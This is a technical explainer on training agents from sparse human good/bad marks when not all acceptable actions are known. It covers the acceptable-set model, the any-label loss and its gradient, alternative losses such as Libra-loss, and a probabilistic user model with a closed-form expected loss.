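# Learning a policy from users' good and bad marks when the acceptable actions are not all known

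## The teaching problem: some actions marked, most left unmarked

In learning from critique, a person watches an agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a game character, a robot or a chatbot) and marks some of its actions good and others bad. A training procedure then adjusts the agent to take the good actions more often and the bad ones less often. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents making one decision after another. The main difficulty is that people mark very few actions. At most moments the agent could take several actions, more than one of which may be acceptable, but the user marks only one or two.

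In a battle game, an agent controls a soldier that can attack any of four enemies, targets 1 to 4, and it attacks target 1. The user later watches a recording of this decision and marks the attack on target 1 bad and an attack on target 2 good, but leaves targets 3 and 4 unmarked. Suppose the user would have been just as happy with target 3 as with target 2, and that target 4 was a poor choice. The agent has only the two marks, which don't show that target 3 is better than target 4.

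This example simplifies a real task, using only four actions because they are enough to show the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) asked ten volunteers to teach an agent to fight small battles in the strategy game Wargus. Each battle had five soldiers on each side, and each soldier could attack any unit on the map, including friendly ones, so each had ten possible actions.

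### Policies, scores and gradients

A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, which in Wargus means where the units stand, how healthy they are and who is attacking whom. An *action* is one of the agent's options in that state. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard aim of the field as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In Wargus, the reward was positive for damage inflicted and negative for damage received, with a bonus for a kill and a penalty for a death. A user's mark judges a single choice as good or bad, without giving it a numerical score.

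The agent first gives each action a score, called a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the score of action a in state s, and the sum runs over every available action b. The probabilities add up to one, and each is above zero. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give this as a usual form for a policy that an algorithm adjusts directly. Judah and colleagues computed the score as a weighted sum of 27 hand-coded features, such as the health of the target and the number of friendly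 units already attacking it. Training changes the weights, written θ.

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the policy fits the data. The simplest loss for a good mark on target 2 is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log π(target 2|s), which is zero when the agent is certain to attack target 2 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all of these numbers at once by a small amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

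For this loss the slopes have a tidy form. A step raises the score of the marked action in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other action in proportion to that action's own probability. Say the agent starts with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four targets, and takes one step of size 1 on the good mark alone, adjusting the scores directly:

| Target | User's mark | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
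| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | bad | 2 | 53% | 1.47 | 32% |
| 2 | good | 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 45% |
| 3 | none | 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 16% |
| 4 | none | 0 | 7% | −0.07 | 7% |

Target 3 has dropped from 20% to 16%, although the user never mentioned it and would have been content with it. Target 4 has also dropped, but by too little to show after rounding. Probability that goes to one action has to come from the others. Bad marks have the opposite effect. If a step lowers the score of target 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, all three remaining targets gain probability, including the poor one. A training procedure therefore cannot ignore unmarked actions, because whatever it does with the marked ones also changes the probabilities of the unmarked ones.

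A mark can also change the scores of unmarked actions when scores come from shared features, as they did in Wargus, because the agent cannot adjust one target's score in isolation. If targets 2 and 3 are both nearly dead, a good mark on target 2 may raise the weight on low health, which also raises target 3's score. This is often desirable, but it depends on the features capturing whatever made target 2 a good choice.

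### Replaying the battle and marking it

A marking session produces a list of triples (s, c+, c−), where s is a state, c+ is the set of actions the user marked good in that state, and c− is the set the user marked bad. The four-target case produces one triple, with target 2 in c+ and target 1 in c−.

Judah and colleagues collected these triples by showing the user a recording of a battle fought by the agent's current policy. The user could pause at any moment, scroll back and forth, and mark any available action of any of the agent's soldiers, including actions the soldier had not taken. Target 2 can therefore get a good mark when the agent attacked target 1. The user did not have to visit any particular state or finish marking one, and the researchers expected one or both sets to be empty in many states. A good mark meant that the user believed the action was among the equally best ones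 in that state, and a bad mark meant that the user believed it was worse than those.

Najar and Chetouani distinguish evaluative feedback, which rates what the agent did, from corrective feedback, which also indicates what it should have done. They list the Wargus study under evaluative feedback, but the study's format allows both, since a good mark on an action the agent did not take is a correction. Users have no way to indicate that they have marked every good action.

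Users marked few actions. Judah and colleagues report totals of 33, 36, 91 and 115 marks for four of the ten users. A single decision point offers fifty soldier-and-action pairs when all five soldiers are alive, so two of these users marked fewer actions in their entire training than were available at one such point.

Users of current software give even fewer marks. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Over nine weeks, users clicked a button on about 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. The buttons apply only to the response the assistant gave, so users cannot mark any other response it might have given.

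Paid annotators can do better, though they also leave some actions unmarked. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that grade computer-using agents, annotators reviewed recorded runs and marked 182 key actions good and 164 bad. They deliberately looked for bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, because a run's outcome does not show whether each step was right. They mostly left merely redundant actions unmarked, so an unmarked step in that data may be one they considered harmless but pointless, rather than good or bad.

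### Why people judge instead of showing

In Wargus, the fighting is fast and several units act at once, so human players normally leave this level of control to the game's default behaviour, which is often poor. For the same reason, having the user play the battle for the agent to copy hardly works. Live praise and blame is also difficult, because the moment passes before the user can respond. A recording that the user can stop and rewind removes the time pressure.

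Judging an action also takes less skill than performing it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the stronger claim that people can evaluate actions without knowing the solution to a problem, as long as they can assess the result of an action and decide whether it was correct. That seems right for a bad mark on target 1, but less clearly right for the good mark on target 2, because the user has to know a better action to name one. This may be part of why users who reject the agent's choice often name a single alternative or none.

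Users could also write rules. Before 2010, several groups had built agents that took advice as logical rules or program-like statements. But Judah and colleagues point out that no experiment had combined more than two or three pieces of such advice, that nobody had tested it on end-users, and that users would first have to learn the advice language.

The user could instead give the agent numerical rewards. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) explains that if the agent is to maximise the sum of these rewards, they have to add up correctly over a whole game. The penalty for making a mess must be larger than the reward for later cleaning it up, or the agent gains by making messes. Few people keep track of such totals in their heads, and they don't need to in order to say that an attack was a bad choice.

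### What the marks leave open

This convenience has three drawbacks: the user reveals only some of the acceptable actions, a missing mark can mean several things, and some marks are wrong.

Judah and colleagues expected that users would often mark the agent's choice bad and possibly one other action good, even when there are several good alternatives. An experiment by Cederborg and colleagues gives some idea of how much learning suffers when a teacher treats one good action as the only one. They had 26 volunteers mark recorded moves in the game Pac-Man, and had the same moves marked by a simulated teacher that knew one policy that always won and marked every departure from it bad. Over a thousand games of learning, agents trained with the volunteers' marks averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 with the simulated teacher's marks and 426 and 354 with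 no teacher. The researchers cautiously attribute the volunteers' advantage to the simulated teacher marking good moves bad. When they looked at the individual marks, they found that it had done this to moves that also led to a win. Its marks still produced higher scores than no marks, probably because there is often only one sensible move in a dangerous position.

Silence is harder to interpret. The same volunteers gave no verdict on about 30% of the moves they watched, and agents learned better when the researchers counted silence as approval. This held even for volunteers who had been told that the agent would take silence as a sign it could have done better. But this does not show that silence means approval, because the recorded moves were much better than random play. Even with no human judgement involved, a data set that labelled every move good beat one that labelled every move bad.

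*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) sorted 227 online training sessions by when the trainer gave feedback. In 125 of them, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and gave no response to incorrect ones, so silence suggested that an action was wrong. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. The trainer did the opposite in only 6, punishing incorrect actions and staying silent about correct ones, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded at all. If a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions she thinks right and 90% of those she thinks wrong, silence is nine times as likely after an action she thinks wrong. For another trainer the ratio could be reversed, so an algorithm has to learn each trainer's habit. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues,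 2014), an algorithm that inferred this habit reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, against 23% for one that assumed every trainer responds to nearly everything.

Neither result applies directly to targets 3 and 4. In both experiments the teacher gave no feedback on an action they had just watched the agent take, but nobody attacked target 3. The user may have thought attacking it was fine and seen no need to add it after marking target 2, or may never have considered it.

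Marks can also be wrong. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators on three games, and found that they gave very different feedback at different moments to near-identical behaviour by the same agent. Some of this inconsistency may come from the pressure of judging live, which replay relieves. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers had a pause after each move, but the researchers still set their algorithm to treat each mark as having only a 70% chance of being correct.

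Random slips of this kind tend to cancel out as marks accumulate, but a consistent bias does not. Such a bias can arise before anyone judges a response, because only some users choose to leave marks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on responses from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that 76% of the clicks in October 2024 and 73% in November were positive. It also warns that the people who click are a self-selected group, and that the conversations they rate may differ systematically from ordinary use. More clicks from the same people would make these percentages more precise but no more representative of other users.

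## The acceptable set and the any-label objective

An algorithm can allow for missing and mistaken marks only if it has a definition of complete and correct marks. To define them, Judah and colleagues assume that each state s has a set of actions O(s), the *acceptable set*, whose actions the user considers equally good and strictly better than any action outside it. In the four-target battle, O(s) contains targets 2 and 3.

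The set describes the user's opinion, which may be wrong about the game. Two users can have different sets for the same state, and one user's set can change over time. Suppose target 4 was about to kill another soldier, so attacking it would have won the battle sooner, but the user didn't notice. Attacking target 4 is the best action but lies outside O(s), so an agent that learned O(s) perfectly would never do it. Judah and colleagues accept this because they expect the set of a reasonably competent user to give useful guidance anyway.

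### When acceptability comes in degrees

The definition sorts actions into two grades, but people often make finer distinctions. Suppose the user would privately score target 2 at 10, target 3 at 9.5, target 1 at 3 and target 4 at 2. Under the literal definition, O(s) now contains only target 2, and target 3 is as unacceptable as target 4, although the user would hardly mind it. A designer could relax the definition to admit every action that scores at least 9. That brings target 3 back in, but the actions in O(s) are no longer equally good. If the objective treats them as interchangeable, a policy that always picks the worst of them does as well as one that always picks the best. The worst is half a point below the best in this case, and would be seven points below it if the threshold were 3.

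Near-ties can also leave the set undefined. Suppose the user can't tell target 2 from target 3, or target 3 from target 4, but can tell that target 2 is better than target 4. The set {2} fails the definition because target 2 is not strictly better than target 3. The set {2, 3} fails because target 3 is not strictly better than target 4, and {2, 3, 4} fails because targets 2 and 4 are not equally good.

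Judah and colleagues write of "optimal/satisfactory" actions, which allows the relaxed version. That version is probably closer to what users do, since someone who marks an action good has rarely checked whether a better one was available. If every action has a grade, the grades can define the acceptable set. *Proximal Targets* (Daimi, 2026) trains a Scrabble player on moves labelled with their probability of winning, and gives the network an extra input between 0 and 1 that sets the desired quality. The acceptable moves are those whose quality rank lies in a band around that number. A user who leaves a few dozen marks provides no such grades, so each action can only be classed as acceptable or not.

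### Three readings of a mark

A designer can treat a mark as a reward, a comparison, or a statement about membership in O(s), and this choice determines what the bad mark on target 1 and the good mark on target 2 imply about target 3.

The marks might be treated as rewards of +1 and −1. Judah and colleagues describe a system by Knox and Stone that learns to predict the user's reward for each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If target 3 resembles target 2 in most respects, its predicted reward might be 0.8. The agent will then always attack target 2, whose predicted reward is 1, although the user never ranked the two. A simpler system that counts unmarked actions as zero would place target 3 halfway between the other two, a ranking the user never gave either. Some systems add the user's rewards to the game's own, and Judah and colleagues object that it is generally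 unclear what the sum means.

The designer could instead treat the two marks as a comparison in which target 2 beats target 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists learning from preferences as a separate family of methods from interactive shaping of rewards by people. A common model gives "2 beats 1" the probability 1/(1 + e^−(z(2) − z(1))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training on it raises target 2's score, lowers target 1's by the same amount, and leaves the scores of targets 3 and 4 unchanged. From the earlier starting scores (2, 1, 1 and 0), one step of size 1 takes target 2 from 20% to 44% and target 1 from 53% to 28%. Target 3 rises from 20% to 21%, and target 4 rises in the same proportion, because the comparison doesn't distinguish between them. A comparison also needs two actions, so if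 the user leaves a single bad mark, the designer has to choose an action that beats the marked one, which adds a claim the user didn't make.

If the marks indicate membership in O(s), the good mark means that target 2 is in the set, and the bad mark means that target 1 is not. Even a bad mark alone would imply that some other action is in the set. Target 3 can't be better than target 2, because no action is better than a member of the set, but it could be equally good or worse, even worse than target 1. A training loss for partial marks still has to assign a probability to target 3 being in the set.

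(COACH, another algorithm for learning from human feedback, uses a further reading, in which a mark rates an action relative to the agent's current behaviour.)

### The any-label likelihood

Suppose for now that an ideal user has given the complete set for each of M states. Judah and colleagues want a policy that is likely to choose some member of the set, and it doesn't matter which one. The probability of doing so in one state is the sum over the members:

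π(O(s)|s) = Σ_{a ∈ O(s)} π(a|s)

The *any-label likelihood* is the product of these sums over all the states:

π(O(s₁)|s₁) × π(O(s₂)|s₂) × … × π(O(s_M)|s_M)

In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm, −Σ log π(O(sᵢ)|sᵢ), which is lowest at the same policy. A policy that attacks target 2 with probability 0.9 and target 3 with probability 0.05 gets the same value as one that attacks each with probability 0.475, because both give the two targets a total probability of 0.95.

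The same loss is also used in image classification, where an annotator may know only that a photo shows a dog. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) points out that the loss is then zero when the classifier puts all of its probability on dog breeds, regardless of how it divides that probability among them. If the annotator's answer covers every class, the probabilities of the covered classes always sum to one, so the loss is always zero and the classifier learns nothing. Likewise, the agent learns nothing from a user who finds every target acceptable.

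When the acceptable sets are complete, the any-label objective is close to treating the marks as rewards. If the reward is 1 for any action in O(s) and 0 for any other, the expected reward in a state is exactly π(O(s)|s). The likelihood multiplies these probabilities across states, whereas expected reward adds them. Suppose one policy acts acceptably with probability 0.7 in each of two states, and another does so with probability 1 in one state and 0.4 in the other. Their average reward is the same, but their likelihoods are 0.49 and 0.40, so the any-label objective favours the more even policy. It also rules out any policy that has zero probability of acting acceptably in any one of the training states, because the whole product is then zero.

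### Two other problems with sets of labels

Two older machine learning problems, in which each example comes with a set of labels, are easy to confuse with this one. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them with an example about finding a safe path through dangerous country. In *multi-label learning*, there are many safe paths and the learner has to find all of them. In *partial-label learning*, there is one safe path, and the learner has to find it in a list that also contains unsafe ones. If there are several safe paths and any of them will do, the paper uses the term *disjunctive supervision*, which is another name for any-label learning.

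If targets 2 and 3 are both acceptable, an agent that always attacks target 2 is perfect by the any-label standard, though it misses target 3 by the multi-label standard. Multi-label methods typically train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, so several labels can have probabilities near one at the same time. A softmax policy can't do that because its probabilities add up to one.

Partial-label learning is harder to tell apart, because it often uses the very same formula. Suppose three volunteers give a bird in a photo three different names, one of which is right. The model assigns a probability P(y|x) to each name y given the photo x, and what it has to explain is how the candidate set S came about:

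P(S|x) = Σ_{y ∈ S} P(y|x) · P(S|y)

If the process that adds the false labels is equally likely to produce S whichever of its members is the true label, P(S|y) is the same for every y in S. It then factors out of the sum and has no effect on training, leaving the summed probability of the labels in S, as in any-label learning. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. With k labels, each label belongs to 2^(k−1) of the possible sets, and the paper's model gives each of those sets probability 1/2^(k−1) when that label is the true one. With four labels, this probability is one in eight.

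In partial-label learning, the formula depends on an assumption about how the wrong candidates got into the set. If volunteers often add "crow" when the bird is a raven but seldom add "raven" when it is a crow, the set {crow, raven} is evidence for raven, and the plain sum ignores this. Any-label learning needs no such assumption, because the sum is already the probability of doing something acceptable. A bird classifier can reach zero training loss by putting all its probability on a false candidate and still be wrong when tested, whereas an agent that puts all its probability on one member of O(s) is right, provided that every action in O(s) is in fact acceptable.

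### How the gradient divides its push

The any-label loss has no preference between members of the set, but gradient descent on it does treat them differently. Raising the score z(a) by a small amount changes π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and changes the probability of every other action b at the rate −π(a)π(b). Adding up these rates over the members of O gives the change in π(O), which is π(a)(1 − π(O)) if a is in the set and −π(a)π(O) if it is not. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so a gradient step pushes each score in proportion to

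π(a)(1 − π(O))/π(O) for an action in O, and −π(a) for an action outside it.

The objective pushes every acceptable action up and every other action down. But the upward push is proportional to π(a), so acceptable actions that are already more likely gain more. For example, if the only two acceptable actions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, then π(O) is 0.4, and the pushes are 0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15.

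A designer who wants the policy to keep using both acceptable actions could train it toward a fixed target that gives each a probability of 0.5. The push on each action is then the target minus its current probability, which is 0.2 for the likelier action and 0.4 for the other. The total is 0.6, the same as under the any-label objective, and the unacceptable actions lose the same amount under both. The objectives differ only in how they divide the push between the two acceptable actions. The any-label gradient is the same as the gradient from a target that copies the policy's current proportions, here 0.75 and 0.25.

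Zombori and colleagues discuss two losses that lie in between. The *β-meritocratic loss*, which comes from work on translating sentences into commands, raises the current proportions to a power β, so that β = 1 gives the any-label gradient and β = 0 the even target. Their own *Libra-loss* is log(1 − π(O)) minus the average of log π(a) over the k acceptable actions. It pushes every acceptable score by exactly 1/k, which keeps the actions' probabilities in the same ratio. For the two actions above, one step of size 1 on the scores has these effects:

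| Training loss | Push on the action at 0.3 | Push on the action at 0.1 | Ratio after the step (3.0 before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-label | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| β-meritocratic, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| Libra | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Even target | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

### Where the concentration leads

Zombori and colleagues prove that if training on the any-label loss continues forever on a single example, all the probability ends up on the acceptable action that was most likely at the start, or is split equally if several tied for most likely. The proof covers a softmax model with separate weights for each action, so it doesn't apply exactly to the Wargus policy, whose actions share weights, or to deep networks. Convergence can also be slow. The gradient contains the factor 1 − π(O), which shrinks as the policy improves, so the most likely action's lead grows more and more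 slowly. In one small example with three actions, the any-label loss took between 8,374 and 9,906 steps to bring the unacceptable action's probability below 0.01%, while Libra-loss took 14.

For a user who really is indifferent between targets 2 and 3, it does no harm if the agent settles on one of them. Settling on one action becomes a problem when something else depends on the other. Suppose two states look identical to the policy, but one has acceptable actions A and B and the other has A and C, so only A is right in both. Zombori and colleagues first trained a model briefly toward B and C, to imitate an unlucky start, and then trained it on the two examples. With three possible actions, models trained with the any-label loss still learned A. With ten they missed A in 20% of 30 trials, and with a hundred they missed it in all of 10 trials, while models trained with Libra-loss kept learning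 it. Because the unlucky start was deliberate, these rates don't measure how often the problem arises by itself. But in another of their tests, with 1,000 ordinary random starts and ten conflicting near-solutions, models trained with Libra-loss found the one consistent answer 95.5% of the time and those trained with the even target 79.7%, while those trained with the any-label loss did very poorly.

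A mistaken mark can do similar damage. If the user marks both actions good in the worked case, but marked the likelier one by mistake, the wrong action gets a push of 0.45 and the correct one only 0.15. Training can then bring the loss close to zero with nearly all the probability on the wrong action. An even target would have left half the probability on the correct action.

But the even target is not a better choice in general. Zombori and colleagues found it clearly inferior to most of the other losses on a standard set of photographs with artificial false candidates added. On the same photographs, the model overfitted with Libra-loss because the loss's push never fades. Multiplying the loss by 1 − π(O) stopped the overfitting.

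Their fairest test of the any-label setting is a database task in which a network has to produce any one of several rules that derive a given fact. They measured the probability of an acceptable rule on new facts, which is the quantity that training on the any-label loss maximises. Over five versions of the task, the network trained on that loss reached between 0.32 and 0.83, against 0.87 to 0.98 for Libra-loss. So even when the any-label likelihood is the right measure of success, training on it directly can give worse results than training on another loss.

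### Learning one of many solutions

The problem gets harder when an acceptable answer has many parts that must fit together. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) studies puzzles with several correct solutions, any of which is acceptable. The networks in the paper fill in all the cells of a grid at once, with a separate probability distribution for each cell.

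Suppose a puzzle has two cells and two solutions, (0,1) and (1,0). The naive approach adds up the ordinary loss for each solution. Its minimum gives both digits probability 0.5 in both cells, so reading off the cells one by one can produce (0,0) or (1,1), neither of which is a solution. Nandwani and colleagues also try the any-label formula, which they call *CC-Loss*, and argue that it has the same problem in networks of this kind. The problem is milder in the two-cell case. If p and q are the probabilities of a 1 in the first and second cell, the summed probability of the solutions is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is highest when the network gives one solution probability 1. But the slope of this sum is zero when p and q are both 0.5, so a network that starts there has no gradient toward either solution.

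When an agent has several parts, actions that are acceptable for each part can be unacceptable together. For example, if two soldiers should attack the same target, and it doesn't matter which, each soldier's acceptable set contains both targets. If the soldiers choose independently, they may attack different ones.

Nandwani and colleagues propose three other ways to train. *MinLoss* trains only on the listed solution closest to the network's current prediction. This favours what the network already predicts even more strongly than the any-label gradient does, and they use ten examples on a line to show how it can fail. Five examples at position 1 must be labelled 1, four at −1 may be labelled either 0 or 1, and one at −2 must be labelled 1. Labelling everything 1 would be correct. But if the model starts with its boundary at 0, it labels the four flexible examples 0, and MinLoss trains it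 to keep doing so. The boundary settles at −0.55, and the example at −2 is still wrongly labelled 0.

*I-ExplR* avoids this by sampling a solution according to the network's own probabilities. *SelectR* trains a second network to choose the solution, and rewards it for every cell where the chosen solution agrees with the first network's prediction.

They tested these methods on three puzzles: N-Queens, where queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attack each other; Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between some cells; and Sudoku. For the first two, they trained on small boards and tested on larger ones. Sudoku puzzles with several solutions had about 14 on average, and the training data listed at most five of them. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles with several solutions that each method solved, averaged over three runs.

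| Training method | N-Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive, all listed solutions | 55.3 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| One arbitrary solution, fixed | 61.1 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 66.9 | 19.1 | 66.4 |
| CC-Loss (any-label) | 75.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| MinLoss | 77.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| I-ExplR | 79.5 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| SelectR | 79.7 | 71.6 | 81.7 |

Discarding every puzzle with several solutions worked better than treating all of its solutions as targets at the same time. The any-label formula accounts for most of the remaining improvement, particularly on Futoshiki, and the more elaborate methods add another two to five points. Part of that gain may not be due to how they choose solutions. I-ExplR's average update is the same as CC-Loss's if its probabilities sum to one over the listed solutions, and both I-ExplR and SelectR also had a choice of pre-training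 stages.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) wanted a network that could return several solutions, since a user may have to reject one for cost or safety reasons. They ran a classical algorithm 20 times on each graph, breaking ties at random, and trained the network to match the average of the outputs. This worked for shortest paths on small graphs, with about 91% of answers correct on 16 nodes, but at most 56% were correct on 64 nodes. It mostly failed for depth-first search, a way of visiting every node in a graph. Even when they drew answers from the true averages instead of the network's estimates, almost none were valid on 16-node graphs, because an average records how often each choice occurs but not which choices belong together.

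Daimi's experiments separate solving a puzzle from finding many of its solutions. A small network improves a draft Sudoku grid in eight passes, and training can aim each pass at a different correct answer. When the target was one arbitrary stored answer, the network solved 2.5% of puzzles with 2 to 64 answers. Using a solver's first answer as the target, which is at least predictable from the puzzle, raised this to 51.3%. Similarly, when users mark only one of several good actions, an agent may learn more easily from someone who always picks the weakest enemy than from someone who picks at random.

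MinLoss solved 98.3% of these puzzles. Daimi's own method, which aims at the correct answer nearest to each pass's input draft rather than its output prediction, solved 98.8%, so the two are almost equal by the any-label standard. But over twenty runs from random starts, the MinLoss network reached only 14.7% of each puzzle's answers, while Daimi's reached 53.6%.

These results come from complete lists of answers. Daimi warns that if a list omits some answers, the nearest listed answer depends on which ones were included, which the network can't know, and some of the blending between answers returns. The method solved 89.3% of Nandwani and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles, which have at most five listed answers each. The two tests use different puzzles, so the incomplete lists may not explain the whole drop. A user who marks target 2 but not target 3 has given the same kind of incomplete list.

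## From partial marks to a training loss

The any-label objective needs the complete set O(s) in every state, but users supply only c+ and c−. Judah and colleagues reject the naive approach of treating c+ as the whole of O(s) and minimising −log π(c+|s), where π(c+|s) is the total probability of the actions marked good. If some unmarked actions are as good as the marked ones, the policy has to learn a strict preference that the user doesn't hold, which they warn makes learning difficult.

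Suppose targets 2 and 3 have the same value on every feature the policy uses. The two targets then get the same score whatever the weights, so the probability of target 2 can never exceed one half and the loss can never fall below log 2, or about 0.69, even though a policy that splits its attacks between the two is already perfect by the user's own standard. If the targets differ in some trivial respect, such as which one stands further north, training can lower the loss by giving weight to that difference. In the next battle the user may mark the southern of two equally good targets, and training then has to undo the change.

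In states with only bad marks, c+ is empty, so π(c+|s) is zero and the loss is infinite whatever the policy does. A designer who took the shortcut would have to discard these states and their bad marks.

### The user model

Instead of guessing one acceptable set, Judah and colleagues assign a probability to every possible set. They call this distribution the *user model* and write it Q(O|c+, c−). It rests on one number for each action, the membership probability w(a), which depends only on the action's mark:

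- w(a) = 1 − ε+ if the user marked a good
- w(a) = ε− if the user marked a bad
- w(a) = δ if the user did not mark a

The probability of a whole set is the product of w(a) over the actions in it and 1 − w(a) over the actions outside it:

Q(O|c+, c−) = Π_{a ∈ O} w(a) × Π_{a ∉ O} (1 − w(a))

The four targets in the battle give 16 possible sets. Target 1 is marked bad and target 2 is marked good, so if marks are never wrong, the twelve sets that contain target 1 or lack target 2 have probability zero. If δ is 0.5, the other four, {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, each have probability 1/4.

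Each error rate is the fraction of marks of one kind that are wrong. For good marks this is ε+, which is easy to confuse with the fraction of unacceptable actions that the user marks good, and can be far larger. Suppose one action in ten is acceptable, and the user marks good half of the acceptable actions and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 actions, the user gives 50 correct good marks and 45 mistaken ones, so ε+ is 45/95, or about 0.47.

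Judah and colleagues intend δ to reflect the domain, in particular how many good actions a state typically has. If a state has ten actions, the user has marked only one of them, as good, and that mark is certainly right, then δ = 0.5 means expecting 5.5 acceptable actions, and δ = 0.1 means expecting 1.9.

### Theorem 1

The loss for a set of marks C collected in M states is

L(θ, C) = −Σᵢ log E[π(O(sᵢ)|sᵢ)]

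where E[·] denotes the average over the user model. For each state, the designer first averages the policy's probability of choosing an acceptable action over all the possible sets, and then takes the logarithm. That average, written E from here on, is the chance that the agent's next action in the state is acceptable, given both the randomness of the policy and the uncertainty about what the user wants.

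Computed directly, the average has one term for every subset of the actions, which is 2^|A| terms if there are |A| actions. A Wargus soldier with ten actions has 1,024 subsets, and a soldier with thirty would have over a billion. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper reduces this to a short formula. The proof takes four lines, here for a single state and with s left out:

E = Σ_O Q(O) π(O)

= Σ_O Q(O) Σ_{a ∈ O} π(a)

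= Σ_a π(a) Σ_{O containing a} Q(O)

= Σ_a π(a) w(a)

The first line is the definition of an average. The second expands π(O) into the sum of the probabilities of the actions in O. The third swaps the order of summation, so the outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over the sets that contain each action. The total stays the same because both orders include every pairing of a set with one of its members exactly once.

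The last line holds because the total probability of all the sets containing a is the probability that a is acceptable. We can check this with the product formula for Q, which gives every set containing a a factor of w(a) that can be taken outside the sum. The remaining sum, over all ways of including or excluding the other actions, equals the product of w(b) + (1 − w(b)) over every other action b, which is 1.

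It remains to group the actions by their marks. Assuming that no action has both a good and a bad mark, the unmarked actions have total probability 1 − π(c+) − π(c−), so

E = (1 − ε+)π(c+) + ε−π(c−) + δ(1 − π(c+) − π(c−))

= δ + (1 − ε+ − δ)π(c+) + (ε− − δ)π(c−)

The loss in the state is −log E. As a check, suppose the agent attacks target 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The four possible sets have policy probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The short formula also gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.2.

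The exchange of sums is a special case of a much older result about sets whose contents are random. According to *random closed sets*, H. E. Robbins showed that the expected size of a random set equals the integral, over all points, of the probability that the set contains the point. In Theorem 1, the points are actions, and the size of a set is the total probability the policy gives to the actions in it.

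The grouped formula uses only the probabilities of marked actions, so it doesn't require a list of the others. This is useful when actions are long sequences, such as sentences. Zombori and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the probabilities of all the disallowed outputs in that case, which rules out some other losses.

### When a mark means what it says

The signs of the two coefficients determine whether marks have their intended effect. Probability on a good-marked action lowers the loss, relative to the same probability on an unmarked action, only if 1 − ε+ − δ is positive. Probability on a bad-marked action raises it only if ε− − δ is negative. Together these conditions put the three membership probabilities in order:

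ε− < δ < 1 − ε+

A designer can break this order without noticing. Suppose δ is 0.1, because few actions are usually acceptable, and ε− is 0.3, because the user is careless. If the agent attacks target 1 with probability 0.7 and the user marks only that attack, as bad, the loss falls as that probability rises. The algebra is correct, because if 30% of the actions a user marks bad are acceptable, against 10% of the unmarked ones, a bad mark is evidence that an action is acceptable. Those rates could occur if the user mostly marks what a fairly competent agent does and the unmarked options are mostly absurd. But a user who marks an action bad and then sees the agent do it more often will reasonably conclude that the system is broken.

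Only the ratios between membership probabilities within a state affect training. Multiplying every w(a) by the same number k multiplies E by k and changes the loss by −log k, which doesn't depend on the policy. In a state with no marks, every action has w(a) = δ, so E is δ for every policy and the state contributes nothing to learning. A state also contributes nothing if the user marks every action good.

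Suppose the user has left only bad marks and these are never wrong. The formula gives E = δ(1 − π(c−)), so the loss is

−log(1 − π(c−)) − log δ

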